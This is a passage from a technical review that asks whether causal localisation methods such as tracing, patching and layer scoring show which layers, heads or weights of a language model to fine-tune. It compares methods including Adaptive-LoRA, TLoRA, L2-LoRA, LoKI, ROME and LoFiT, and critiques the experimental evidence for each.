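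*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) proposes a third option, which is to predict from the original weights where the mechanism will be after fine-tuning and use that prediction to choose what to train. All three methods are based on the premise that locating mechanisms in the original model is not enough to decide what to train, at least for abilities the model has yet to learn.

### Amplifying correct reasoning

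Prakash and colleagues propose a method, Constructive Circuit Amplification, for abilities that a model has but uses unreliably. For example, a model may solve a mathematical word problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Causal scoring is difficult here because the solution runs over many tokens, and it is not obvious at which token to measure.

Prakash and colleagues look for the token at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they collect a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. They give the model longer and longer beginnings of the incorrect solution and let it finish each one by always choosing the most probable next token. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong. In a problem about a class of 67 pupils, the model reaches the right answer if "6 girls were absent, but" is followed by "the", and a wrong answer if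 it is followed by "no". Choosing the first token where the two solutions differ would have picked a comma in one and a full stop in the other, which did not affect the outcome.

This turns a long solution into a choice between two tokens, and a logit difference can serve as the behaviour metric. Prakash and colleagues next search for components that favour the right token. They give every query, key and value head and every MLP neuron a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which increases its output $h_i$:

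$$h_i \leftarrow (1 + m_i)\, h_i$$

They then adjust all the mask values together by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\big(\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The second term keeps the number of selected components small. Finally, the researchers update only those components, taking up to 50 gradient steps on the same logit difference, and keep the version of the model that solves the most validation problems.

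The method raised accuracy by up to 11.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. It changed as few as 1.59% of the components, and scores for general knowledge, trivia and truthfulness moved very little. The 11.4% and 1.59% are the best figures across several models and may not come from the same model. Each MLP neuron counts as one component in the 1.59%, so that figure is not comparable with Chen and colleagues' 4% of heads.

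The gain is measured against the original model, so by itself it does not show that uniform fine-tuning on the same pairs of tokens would do worse. It also does not show that the model improved at mathematics generally. Each of the benchmark's 100 templates supplied 20 test problems, and the templates that the model found hard each supplied another 26 problems for training. The test therefore included new versions of problems whose structure the model had already practised.

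Even with these reservations, Prakash and colleagues' selection step has an advantage over the scores used in pinpoint tuning. Patching and ablation measure what happens when a component loses its normal input or output, whereas Prakash and colleagues measure what happens when it does more of what it already does, and then train it in that direction. For a developer who wants to strengthen an ability, this is a much better guide to where training will help. It is still imperfect, because a gradient step can change what a component computes as well as how strongly it contributes.

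## The case for using layer scores to train some layers and shield others

Scoring whole layers is simpler than scoring heads, and a model has so few layers that researchers can test every one with real interventions. A high score means that the model relies on that layer when processing the test prompts, but this can be a reason either to train the layer or to leave it alone. A developer may train it because changes there will have a large effect on the output, or leave it alone because those changes could break something the model does well. Researchers have built methods on both ideas, and they often disagree about the first few layers.

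### Training the highest-scoring layers

Zuo and colleagues call their method Adaptive-LoRA. For an input $x$, let $t^*$ be the token that the original model considers most probable next, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$. The layer's score is

$$I_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\,\big|p(t^*) - p(t^* \mid a_l \leftarrow 0)\big| + \big|p(t^*) - p(t^* \mid m_l \leftarrow 0)\big|\,\Big]$$

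If the model gives its top token a probability of 0.60, and this falls to 0.45 without the layer's attention block and to 0.20 without its MLP, the layer scores 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 on that input. A rise to 0.75 would add the same 0.15 to the score as the fall to 0.45.

The method doesn't need correct answers, because $t^*$ is whatever the model was about to produce. The score therefore measures how sensitive the model's next word is to each layer, not how much the layer contributes to a behaviour the developer chose. A developer working on sycophancy would have to replace $p(t^*)$ with a metric such as the balance between "Apologies" and "Yes".

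For question answering, the choice of token seems to matter little. Zuo and colleagues scored the layers again on 500 questions, using the correct answer in place of the top prediction. The two sets of selected layers had a Jaccard similarity (the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.81, and the resulting models scored 58.5% and 58.7%. This may be because some layers are so basic to how the model works that silencing them disrupts every prediction.

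In the main experiment, Adaptive-LoRA scored the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 250 inputs and put rank-16 adapters in the eight highest-scoring layers. After three epochs on 10,000 commonsense examples, the model averaged 59.1% on eight tests, compared with 56.9% when all 28 layers had LoRA adapters. A separate run on 5,000 mathematics problems gave 43.3%, compared with 41.1% for all-layer LoRA. Adaptive-LoRA also led by 1.3 to 2.3 points at ranks 4, 8 and 32.

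The adapters changed only the query, key and value matrices, although the score also includes the effect of the MLP. When Zuo and colleagues analysed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, MLPs accounted for 58% of the measured effect. A layer can therefore be selected mostly because of its MLP, which training doesn't change.

Concentrating the adapters in fewer layers looks even better when the number of trainable weights is similar. Rank-16 adapters in eight layers (about 852,000 weights) scored 59.1%, while rank-4 adapters in all layers (about 745,000 weights) scored 48.5%. Billa's placement experiments usually found the opposite, with small adapters in every layer doing best. The learning rate may explain some of the difference. Zuo and colleagues used 0.0001 for their main comparison and report no search for a better value. All-layer LoRA improved by 12 points between rank 4 and rank 32, which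 may mean that the low-rank runs learned too slowly at that learning rate. LoRA+, which gives an adapter's two matrices different learning rates, reached 57.9% at rank 16 with all layers trained, closing almost half of the gap to Adaptive-LoRA.

The headline result also comes from a single random seed. Zuo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds on other models:

| Model | Adapter rank | Training examples | Average gain over all-layer LoRA (points) |
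|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 16 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 4 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 16 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 4 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10,000 | 0.2 |

In the first five rows, the gain varied by only a few tenths of a point between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in training. The two Qwen3 models showed hardly any gain.

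Some of the single-seed gains are weaker than they look. Qwen2.5-3B improved by 1.9 points on average but got worse on five of the eight tests. Most of that gain comes from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where all-layer LoRA scored 60.6% at rank 16 but 76.0% at rank 8 and 74.2% at rank 32. Without PIQA, the gain is 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved by 1.5 points, but both versions scored at or near chance on seven of the eight tests.

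Even a tie would have some practical value, since the adapters are 3.5 times smaller. Zuo and colleagues calculate that a company storing a hundred rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B would need 0.34 GB instead of 1.19 GB. Each training step is only 8% to 13% faster, because the selected layers usually include layer 0, so the gradient still has to travel back through the whole model.

### Whether other layers would do as well

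Any eight layers might have beaten all-layer LoRA, so that result does not show that the scores picked good layers. To test the scores, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned a 36-layer model on 3,000 Chinese instructions. They compared the highest-scoring layers with random, first and last layers by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Layers trained | Highest scores | Random | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
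| 4 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| 8 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 17.3 | 19.8 |
| 12 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Training the highest-scoring layers worked better than training random ones at every budget up to 28 layers, which is evidence that the scores carry useful information. But with a budget of four or eight layers, training the first layers worked practically as well and required no measurement. Choosing layers by score was clearly better than choosing the first layers at budgets between 12 and 20, but worse at 28.

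The table also seems to conflict with the main result. In the table, training more layers always helped, and perplexity was more than twice as high with the best 12 layers as with all 36. On the commonsense tests, however, training eight layers worked better than training 28. Zuo and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers acts as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting its training examples too closely. That could reconcile the two results, because a model that is worse at predicting text like its training data can still be better at answering test questions. It would also mean that part of the benefit comes from training fewer layers, regardless of which ones.

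In a different experiment, the choice of layers made much less difference. Zuo and colleagues trained eight of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers and restricted the method's selection to the second half of the model. Perplexity rose by 0.6% on programming instructions and 1.8% on English ones. Training the last eight layers instead raised it by 2.2% and 4.4%. But training ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as all-layer LoRA, because the frozen early layers need no backward pass and their outputs can be reused in later epochs.

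The only accuracy figure for random layers comes from a test on Qwen-3B, where random layers gave 70.2% and layers chosen with the right data gave 75.2%. Zuo and colleagues do not state which dataset the random-layer model was trained on, or how many random selections they tried.

### Whether each task needs its own layers

The argument for scoring layers separately for each task is that the important layers differ between tasks. Zuo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with four datasets covering Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming problems and general dialogue. They took the top seven of the model's 24 layers for each dataset and found that the average Jaccard similarity between these sets of layers was 39.5%. They conclude that which layers are important depends heavily on the task.

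Two random sets of seven layers would have an average similarity of about 18%, so the datasets agreed more than twice as much as expected by chance. Nearly all of this agreement comes from layers 0, 1 and 2, which were in the top seven for every dataset. Three of the six pairs of datasets had no other layers in common. Across all six pairs, the average was about 0.8 other shared layers, which is about what you would get by picking each dataset's remaining four layers at random from the other 21.

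Below the first three layers, some of the differences between the tasks' rankings are probably real rather than noise. When Zuo and colleagues scored the same model five times, each time with 30 different inputs from one distribution, the average similarity was 65%, or about 5.5 of seven layers in common. That is far more agreement than between tasks. The Chinese and English instructions, which are similar tasks in two languages, also shared six of their seven layers. The comparison between repeated measurements and tasks is not exact, because the repeated scores came from the original model and the scores for the four datasets came from models with trained adapters.

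The differences seem to matter less for accuracy. Zuo and colleagues chose layers in Qwen-3B using programming problems, then trained them on English instructions. The model scored 73.5%, compared with 75.2% when both steps used English instructions. Training randomly chosen layers gave 70.2%. If that training also used English instructions, choosing layers with programming problems still gave about two thirds of the improvement over random choice. Much of that improvement could come from the early layers that every task selects.

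None of these experiments measured side effects. Zuo and colleagues tested their models only on the kinds of task the models were trained on, so a model could have lost other abilities without affecting the results.

### Tracing the gap between English and Arabic

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) uses tracing to set the borders of blocks of neighbouring layers, then ordinary validation to choose which block to train. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, an open 40-layer model, answered 57.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly in English and 50.8% in the original Arabic. Of the questions it got right in English, it got 29.6% wrong in Arabic. The researchers wanted to know whether the model lacked the knowledge in Arabic or failed to use it.

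The researchers ran each question in Arabic and replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from the English version. Before layer 24, this closed almost none of the gap between the languages. At layer 24, it closed more than 80%, and the highest figure was 171%, meaning the patched runs overshot the English result. The researchers then converted each layer's state into next-token predictions and computed the KL divergence between the English and Arabic predictions. They marked layer 34, the first layer where this divergence was more than one standard deviation above its average over all layers.

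The researchers interpret the patching result as evidence that the failure has a precise location. A simpler interpretation is that the English run has largely formed its answer by layer 24, so copying its state into the Arabic run repairs the output no matter where the Arabic run went wrong.

The two borders give five candidate blocks, including the whole model. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on each block, tried five learning rates per block, and chose layers 1 to 34 based on performance on held-out questions. They call the result TLoRA. They also trained with an alignment term that penalises divergence between English and Arabic predictions at layer 34. In the table, the multiple-choice figures are averages over four Arabic benchmarks, and the last two columns come from models trained with the alignment term.

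| Layers trained | Multiple choice, with alignment (%) | Multiple choice, without alignment (%) | Short answers (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 55.5 | 30.1 | 44 |
| 1–40 | 59.5 | 41.6 | 25.5 | 68 |
| 1–24 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 72 |
| 1–34 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 29.7 | 64 |
| 24–40 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 38.1 | 76 |
| 34–40 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 26.5 | 75 |

TLoRA reportedly beats standard LoRA by 20.6 points, but the standard LoRA run had collapsed. It scored 41.6%, far below the untrained model, and produced repetitive text. It was trained without the alignment term, at more than six times the learning rate used for layers 1 to 34 without that term. With the term added, full-model LoRA reached 59.5%, so TLoRA's lead in a fair comparison is 2.7 points, or 1.2 when both use the same learning rate. On the benchmark that supplied the training questions, the two methods scored about the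 same, at 62.1% and 61.9%. They also repaired the original failure almost equally well. The share of questions that the model got right in English but wrong in Arabic fell to 19.0% with TLoRA and 20.2% with full-model LoRA.

The small advantage that remains also depends on which layer the alignment term acts on. When the researchers moved it from layer 34 to layer 29 or layer 40 and still trained layers 1 to 34, the multiple-choice average fell to about 59%, slightly below full-model LoRA. They also repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and chose layers 1 to 18. Training those layers gave an average of 42.6%, compared with 42.7% for training every layer.

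The clearest result on multiple-choice questions is that training only layers 24 to 40 left the model worse than before. Patching closed the gap in these layers, so a policy of training high-scoring layers would choose them. The exact choice of the last layer to train matters much less, since layers 1 to 24 did nearly as well as layers 1 to 34 without the alignment term. Layers 1 to 34, the best block, make up 85% of the model, so TLoRA amounts to freezing the last six layers. The LayerTracer study likewise found that training the shallow layers and freezing the deep ones beat training the whole model.

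But layers 24 to 40 gave the best short answers and the best dialogue, even though all the training examples were multiple-choice questions. The dialogue result depended on the alignment term. Without it, the same block scored 33% on dialogue, against 71% for layers 1 to 34. The advantage on short answers remained but shrank from 8.4 points to 2.3. A developer who picked layers by their multiple-choice results would have missed the short-answer advantage.

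### Shielding the layers that hold general knowledge

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, also find high scores in the early layers, but draw the opposite conclusion. They adapted causal tracing to longer outputs by adding noise to randomly chosen tokens of the input and summing the indirect effect over every token in the correct answer:

$$\text{IE}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{noise}}, v^{(t,l)}\big) - p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{noise}}\big)\Big]$$

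Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $v^{(t,l)}$ is the restored activation. The result is averaged over a dataset and normalised across layers.

In Llama-2-7B, the scores for commonsense, mathematics and code were highest in the lower layers. In versions that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics or code, the high scores had shifted to later layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers hold general knowledge from the original training and that fine-tuning adds task knowledge higher up. On this view, fine-tuning should protect the lower layers and update the upper ones.

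Causal tracing alone is weak support for using layer scores to decide which layers to train. Restoring an early activation at a token that received noise undoes the noise before most of the model has processed it, so early layers could score highly whatever knowledge they hold.

Zhang and colleagues' training experiments are more convincing. They started with all 32 layers frozen and let a few train, beginning from either the bottom or the top of the model. They then measured general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the target ability on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems.

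| Layers trained | MMLU, from the bottom (%) | AddSub, from the bottom (%) | MMLU, from the top (%) | AddSub, from the top (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 3.3 | 44.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 40.4 | 3.3 | 43.9 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 4.1 | 43.7 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 41.7 | 11.1 | 43.9 | 17.2 |

Training the bottom two layers lowered the model's MMLU score by more than three points and did not improve its AddSub score, while training the top two layers raised its AddSub score by ten points with almost no loss on MMLU. When single layers were trained on mathematics problems, later layers again gave larger gains and smaller losses. These results are direct evidence about training, which causal scores alone cannot provide. However, the top layers may have mainly learned how to present an answer. The original model scored only 3% on simple addition and subtraction, which suggests that it often did not answer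 in the expected form.

L2-LoRA turns the finding into a penalty on each layer's adapter, with the strength of the penalty proportional to the layer's score for general knowledge. But the version that Zhang and colleagues tested does not use the measured scores. To avoid the cost of tracing, they replaced them with a fixed schedule:

$$P_l = \begin{cases} 1 & l < L/3 \\[2pt] \tau + (1-\tau)\left(1 - \dfrac{l - L/3}{L/3}\right)^{3} & L/3 \le l \le 2L/3 \\[2pt] \tau & l > 2L/3 \end{cases}$$

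The first third of the model gets the full penalty, the last third gets the minimum penalty, $\tau$, and the penalty falls steeply in between. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, a layer halfway up would have a penalty of 0.21. Every 32-layer model gets the same penalties, regardless of what tracing that model would have shown. The results are therefore evidence about a depth rule that tracing suggested, not about causal scores.

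Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama-7B on 170,000 commonsense examples. Its MMLU score fell from 29.8% to 28.3% with L2-LoRA and to 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. L2-LoRA also scored higher on a test of the target task, with 65.6% against 61.3%. The figures for ordinary LoRA come from another paper. In a second experiment, which begins with the same training data, ordinary LoRA scored 25.7% on MMLU, which halves L2-LoRA's advantage on that benchmark.

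The second experiment then trained the model on mathematics, followed by general instructions. After mathematics, L2-LoRA scored 23.8% on MMLU and LoRA scored 23.1%. After general instructions, they scored 23.6% and 23.3%. Guessing gives about 25%, so neither method preserved anything this test could detect. The original model scored less than five points above guessing, so MMLU was a poor test of how much the model forgot.

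The results on mathematics are stronger. Llama-2-7B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems after training with L2-LoRA, compared with 60.6% for LoRA and 66.5% for full fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test an equal penalty on every layer. Any penalty on change should reduce forgetting, and it can also improve accuracy by preventing overfitting. Without that test, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement comes from protecting the lower layers in particular.

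### Shielding within every layer

A layer is a large unit to protect. *LoKI* (Low-damage Knowledge Implanting), by Wang, Ping and colleagues, finds the weights within each layer that contribute little to general knowledge and puts the new knowledge there.

They work on the second matrix of each MLP. Each row of this matrix produces one number of the MLP's output, and Wang, Ping and colleagues treat each row as a unit that stores knowledge. LoKI has three stages:

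1. Run the model on MMLU questions and estimate how much each row affects the output, using seven steps of integrated gradients.
2. For each question, list the lowest-scoring rows in every layer. Keep the rows that appear on these lists most often, with the same number from each layer.
3. Train those rows on the new task and freeze every other weight in the model.

If a developer trains 10% of the rows in a model with 4,096 rows per layer, 409 rows are trained in each layer. The scores are estimated from gradients rather than measured by patching. As written, the formula averages the gradient but omits the multiplication by the activation that integrated gradients normally include. It therefore measures how sensitive the output is to a row more than how much the row contributes to the output.

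Scoring Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about ten seconds per question, but a developer needs to do it only once per model, because the scores concern general knowledge rather than the new task. Scores from a smaller sample of questions selected 97.6% of the rows chosen using all of MMLU. This selection was much more stable than Zuo and colleagues' layer rankings, although the two measures of stability are not directly comparable.

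Wang and colleagues' heatmaps of these scores are evidence against training or shielding whole layers, because the rows that matter most for general knowledge and the rows that matter least lie mostly in the same layers. If the pattern holds in other models, a layer with a high score may also have the most spare capacity. Freezing that layer would waste the capacity, and training all of it would put the most important rows at risk.

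LoKI takes an equal number of rows from every layer. Wang and colleagues argue that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so concentrating new knowledge in a few would disturb that process. They report that choosing the lowest-scoring rows across the whole model, regardless of layer, made forgetting worse. LoKI therefore uses scores only to choose which rows to train within each layer, not to decide how much to train each layer.

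### When each policy makes sense

The policies conflict less than they seem to, because their scores measure different things. Zuo and colleagues score layers using examples of the task they are about to train the model on. L2-LoRA and LoKI are meant to protect the model's existing knowledge, so their scores measure a layer's importance to general knowledge. A layer can be important to both the task and general knowledge. The early layers of a language model probably are, since all later layers depend on their output, and they would then rank at the top of both lists.

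A developer who cares only about the target task and wants small adapters has some reason to train the layers with the highest task scores. A company that attaches a different adapter to the same model for each customer might be in this position, because it can remove the adapter whenever it needs the original abilities back. When one fine-tuned model has to do everything, shielding is more attractive, and training the highest-scoring layers is risky unless the developer also measures what the model forgets.

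A developer who wants less sycophancy without losing accuracy in arithmetic could score each layer twice, once for sycophancy and once for arithmetic. Suppose layer 2 scores 0.30 on both, while layer 15 scores 0.15 for sycophancy and 0.03 for arithmetic. Layer 15 is probably the better layer to train, because it has half of layer 2's effect on sycophancy and only a tenth of its effect on arithmetic. Choosing by the sycophancy score alone would select layer 2. None of the methods above combines two scores this way.

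Experiments have given conflicting results about which layers learn best. Early layers did better than late ones on Chinese instructions and on Arabic multiple-choice questions, while late layers did better on AddSub and on short medical answers in Arabic. A model may need changes in early layers to read an unfamiliar kind of input, and changes near the output to answer in a new form. There is little evidence for this, and Arabic dialogue fits the pattern only when training includes the alignment term. But if the idea is right, we can't tell which kind of change a task needs from a score that measures only how much the model depends on a layer.

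Validation can show which layers to train for a particular task. Tracing Mistral-Small took under four GPU-hours and narrowed the candidates to five blocks of layers, so the researchers could train each one and compare them on held-out questions. If they had relied on the patching scores alone and trained layers 24 to 40, the model would have answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than it did before training.

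## The case that localisation does not show where to train

Sceptics argue that even a perfectly accurate causal map is a poor guide to what changing a component's weights would achieve.

### Causal role and the effect of training

Some simple algebra shows how the two can differ. Take a weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $h$ into an output $a = Wh$, which the layer adds to the residual stream, and let $g = \partial F/\partial a$ be the gradient of the behaviour metric at that output. With $a'$ for the output on a second prompt, the attribution-patching estimate of the causal score is

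$$\text{score} \approx \big|(a' - a)^\top g\big|$$

Training changes $W$ instead. The gradient of $F$ with respect to $W$ is $g h^\top$, so a weight change of length $\delta$ can move the metric on this prompt by at most about

$$\delta\,\|g\|\,\|h\|$$

Both expressions contain $g$, so both are small for a layer whose output hardly affects the metric. But the score also depends on how much the layer's output differs between the two prompts, while the effect of training also depends on the size of the layer's input. Training a layer can therefore have a large effect even if the layer currently contributes nothing to the behaviour.

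The side effects of training a layer depend on how similar its inputs are across prompts. A weight change learned on a prompt where the layer's input is $h$ shifts the output on another prompt, where the input is $h_2$, in proportion to $h^\top h_2$. A layer is therefore a safe place to train if its inputs on the target prompts are nearly orthogonal to its inputs elsewhere, which a causal score for the target behaviour does not measure.

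As a toy example, let $F$ be the logit difference between "Apologies" and "Yes" after a user objects to a correct answer. Two layers contribute to $F$, each by multiplying a signal from the prompt by a single weight. Both signals are zero when the user doesn't object.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal the layer reads | 1 | 5 |
| Weight | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to $F$ | 2 | 0 |
| Causal score | 2 | 0 |
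| Weight change that brings $F$ to zero | −2 | −0.4 |

Layer 1 produces the whole behaviour, and any form of patching or ablation would identify it. But layer 2 can cancel the behaviour with a fifth of the weight change, because its input signal is five times as strong. If both weights move at the same speed, $F$ reaches zero when each has moved by 1/3, and layer 2 accounts for five sixths of the reduction. Multipliers proportional to the causal scores would be 2 for layer 1 and 0 for layer 2, and training would take three times as many steps.

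Layer 2 is the easiest place to change the behaviour but not necessarily the best. Suppose the user words the objection differently, and layer 2's input signal drops from 5 to 2 while layer 1's stays at 1. A model with only layer 2 trained then has $F = 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1.2$, so more than half of the preference for apologising returns, while a model with layer 1 trained still has $F = 0$. Causal scores might therefore be a poor guide to where training works fastest but still help to find a change that holds when the wording differs.

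### Tracing facts, then rewriting them

Most of the evidence for the sceptics' view comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which compares tracing effect with editing success fact by fact. It uses 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet Meng and colleagues' ROME method succeeds on facts like these when it edits a layer between 4 and 9.

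To score a layer for a given fact, the researchers restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers centred on it and took the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability that noise had removed. They then edited the same fact at each of nine layers, trying to make the model give the false answer. They measured success by a rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

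where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

If the best place to rewrite a fact is where the model stores it, edits at a layer should work better for facts with a high tracing effect at that layer. For ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

The researchers also used linear regression to predict ROME's rewrite score from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

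These figures may understate the value of tracing. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than failed edits to the last layer, and tracing had almost no variation left to explain. Constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer with Adam and limits how far each weight can move, is a fairer test and closer to the methods in question. Here the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 75.8%. Tracing therefore explained less than a hundredth of the variation that the choice of layer left unexplained.

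A fact's location might matter more for erasing or strengthening the fact than for inserting a false answer. The researchers therefore defined four other editing problems and tested each with four methods. These were ROME, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, constrained fine-tuning of five adjacent layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its edit over several layers. The table shows how many percentage points of variation the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

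| Editing problem | Goal | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model answer as it does when noise hides the subject | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
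| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise hides the subject | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The tracing effect never added more than 3.2 points, whereas the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average.

### Why Fact Forcing is different

Only Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed a clear positive relationship, with tracing explaining about 9% of the variation that the choice of layer left unexplained. The researchers compared the editing problems to narrow down the cause. The target answer doesn't seem to matter, because inserting a false answer and strengthening a true one gave similar results. The direction of the change doesn't seem to matter either, because erasing and amplifying a fact also gave similar results. The remaining candidate is the noised input.

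The causal tracing score is most informative when the training closely matches the tracing test, as in Fact Forcing, which trains a layer to restore the right answer while noise hides the subject. Even then, developers would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since developers rarely need a model to answer questions whose subject is hidden.

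A developer could try to apply the same principle elsewhere by choosing an intervention that resembles the intended training, as Prakash and colleagues' masks do to some extent.

### How far the result reaches

The result holds under many variations. The researchers repeated parts of the analysis with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with a window of ten layers instead of five, and with zero ablation in place of restoring. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are stored partly in every layer. For ROME, tracing added 0.2 points on these facts.

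They also tested two other outcomes that matter for fine-tuning: whether the edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, and whether it left similar subjects alone, so that an edit about Paris doesn't change Marseille. Tracing explained at most 2.7 more points of the variation in the first outcome and 2.0 in the second. But with constrained fine-tuning for Error Injection, the choice of layer also explained little, at most 6.1% of the variation for paraphrases and 1.4% for similar subjects. Layer choice therefore mattered very little for how well the change generalised, although it mattered a great deal for whether this kind of training inserted the false answer.

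The regression is less conclusive about layer multipliers than about individual facts. It tests whether tracing a particular fact helps once the layer is known, but a multiplier comes from scores averaged over many prompts. If the average profile correctly identified the better layers, this would appear in the regression as an effect of layer, because each layer has its own baseline. The results for tracing alone would include any such benefit, though noise in individual traces would dilute it. These results range from 0% to 10.4% across the twenty combinations of problem and method, which is discouraging but does not rule out some value in an average.

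The experiments also cover only edits to MLPs in two models with at most 6 billion weights, using short English statements of fact. Teaching a model not to give in to pressure may be different, since it takes many examples and may involve attention heads.

The researchers suggest that edits can succeed where the fact isn't stored because one layer can override what others have contributed, as layer 2 does in the toy example. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also point out a difficulty with this idea. Swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, so later layers evidently depend on receiving the right information at the right depth. One would therefore expect the layer where an edit adds a new fact to matter more than it did.

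### Steering truthfulness through random heads

A located component may look special only because the test is crude. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this possibility on attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's Llama-7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

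Wang and Veitch first reproduced an earlier method, inference-time intervention. It trains a linear probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes an answer, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones. Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Their main measure was truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model could not score well by refusing to answer. The selected heads did far better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

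This result does not establish that truthfulness is located in those heads, because the random heads may have failed due to their steering vectors rather than their location. The method uses the same activations to rank the heads and to compute the vectors, so a head whose activations separate true from false answers poorly gets both a low rank and a poor vector.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the intervention. Their objective raises the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones, up to a threshold. For a chosen set of heads $H$ in a layer, the trained edit to the residual stream is

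$$r \leftarrow r + (u^\top o) \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and $W_h$ is the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the stream. Training finds the vector $u$, which sets the strength of the edit at each token, and the vectors $b_h$, which set its direction. This is a rank-1 LoRA adapter with its output confined to the chosen heads.

Training edits on only the 16 located heads worked about as well as training the same kind of adapter with no restriction on heads. But many of the random sets did just as well, including sets that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted adapter, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

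The single-head result is less surprising given that only the directions $b_h$ are confined to the chosen head. The strength $u^\top o$ can depend on all 32 heads in the same layer. A random set of 16 heads covers about 13 of the model's 32 layers, so the edit can use information from roughly 400 heads, possibly including some of the located ones. The experiment shows that a developer can change the behaviour without writing through the located heads, but it does not show that every head contains information about truthfulness.

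The located heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored only by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not by text it generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it generates. They located the heads with probes, so their experiment does not test causal tracing directly. But it shows that an advantage under a fixed intervention can disappear under training, and patching and ablation are also fixed interventions.

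### Selected heads that beat random ones

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) reached a different result with a similar experiment. Their method, LoFiT, selects about 3% of a model's attention heads in one round of training and trains only those heads in a second round.

In the first round, every head $i$ gets a vector of scaling factors $A_i$, which multiplies its output $z_i$:

$$z_i \leftarrow (1 + A_i) \odot z_i$$

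The original weights stay frozen. In the first round, LoFiT trains the factors on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero, and selects the heads whose vectors $A_i$ have the largest norms. In the second round, it discards the factors, learns one offset vector for each selected head, and adds it to that head's output at every token.

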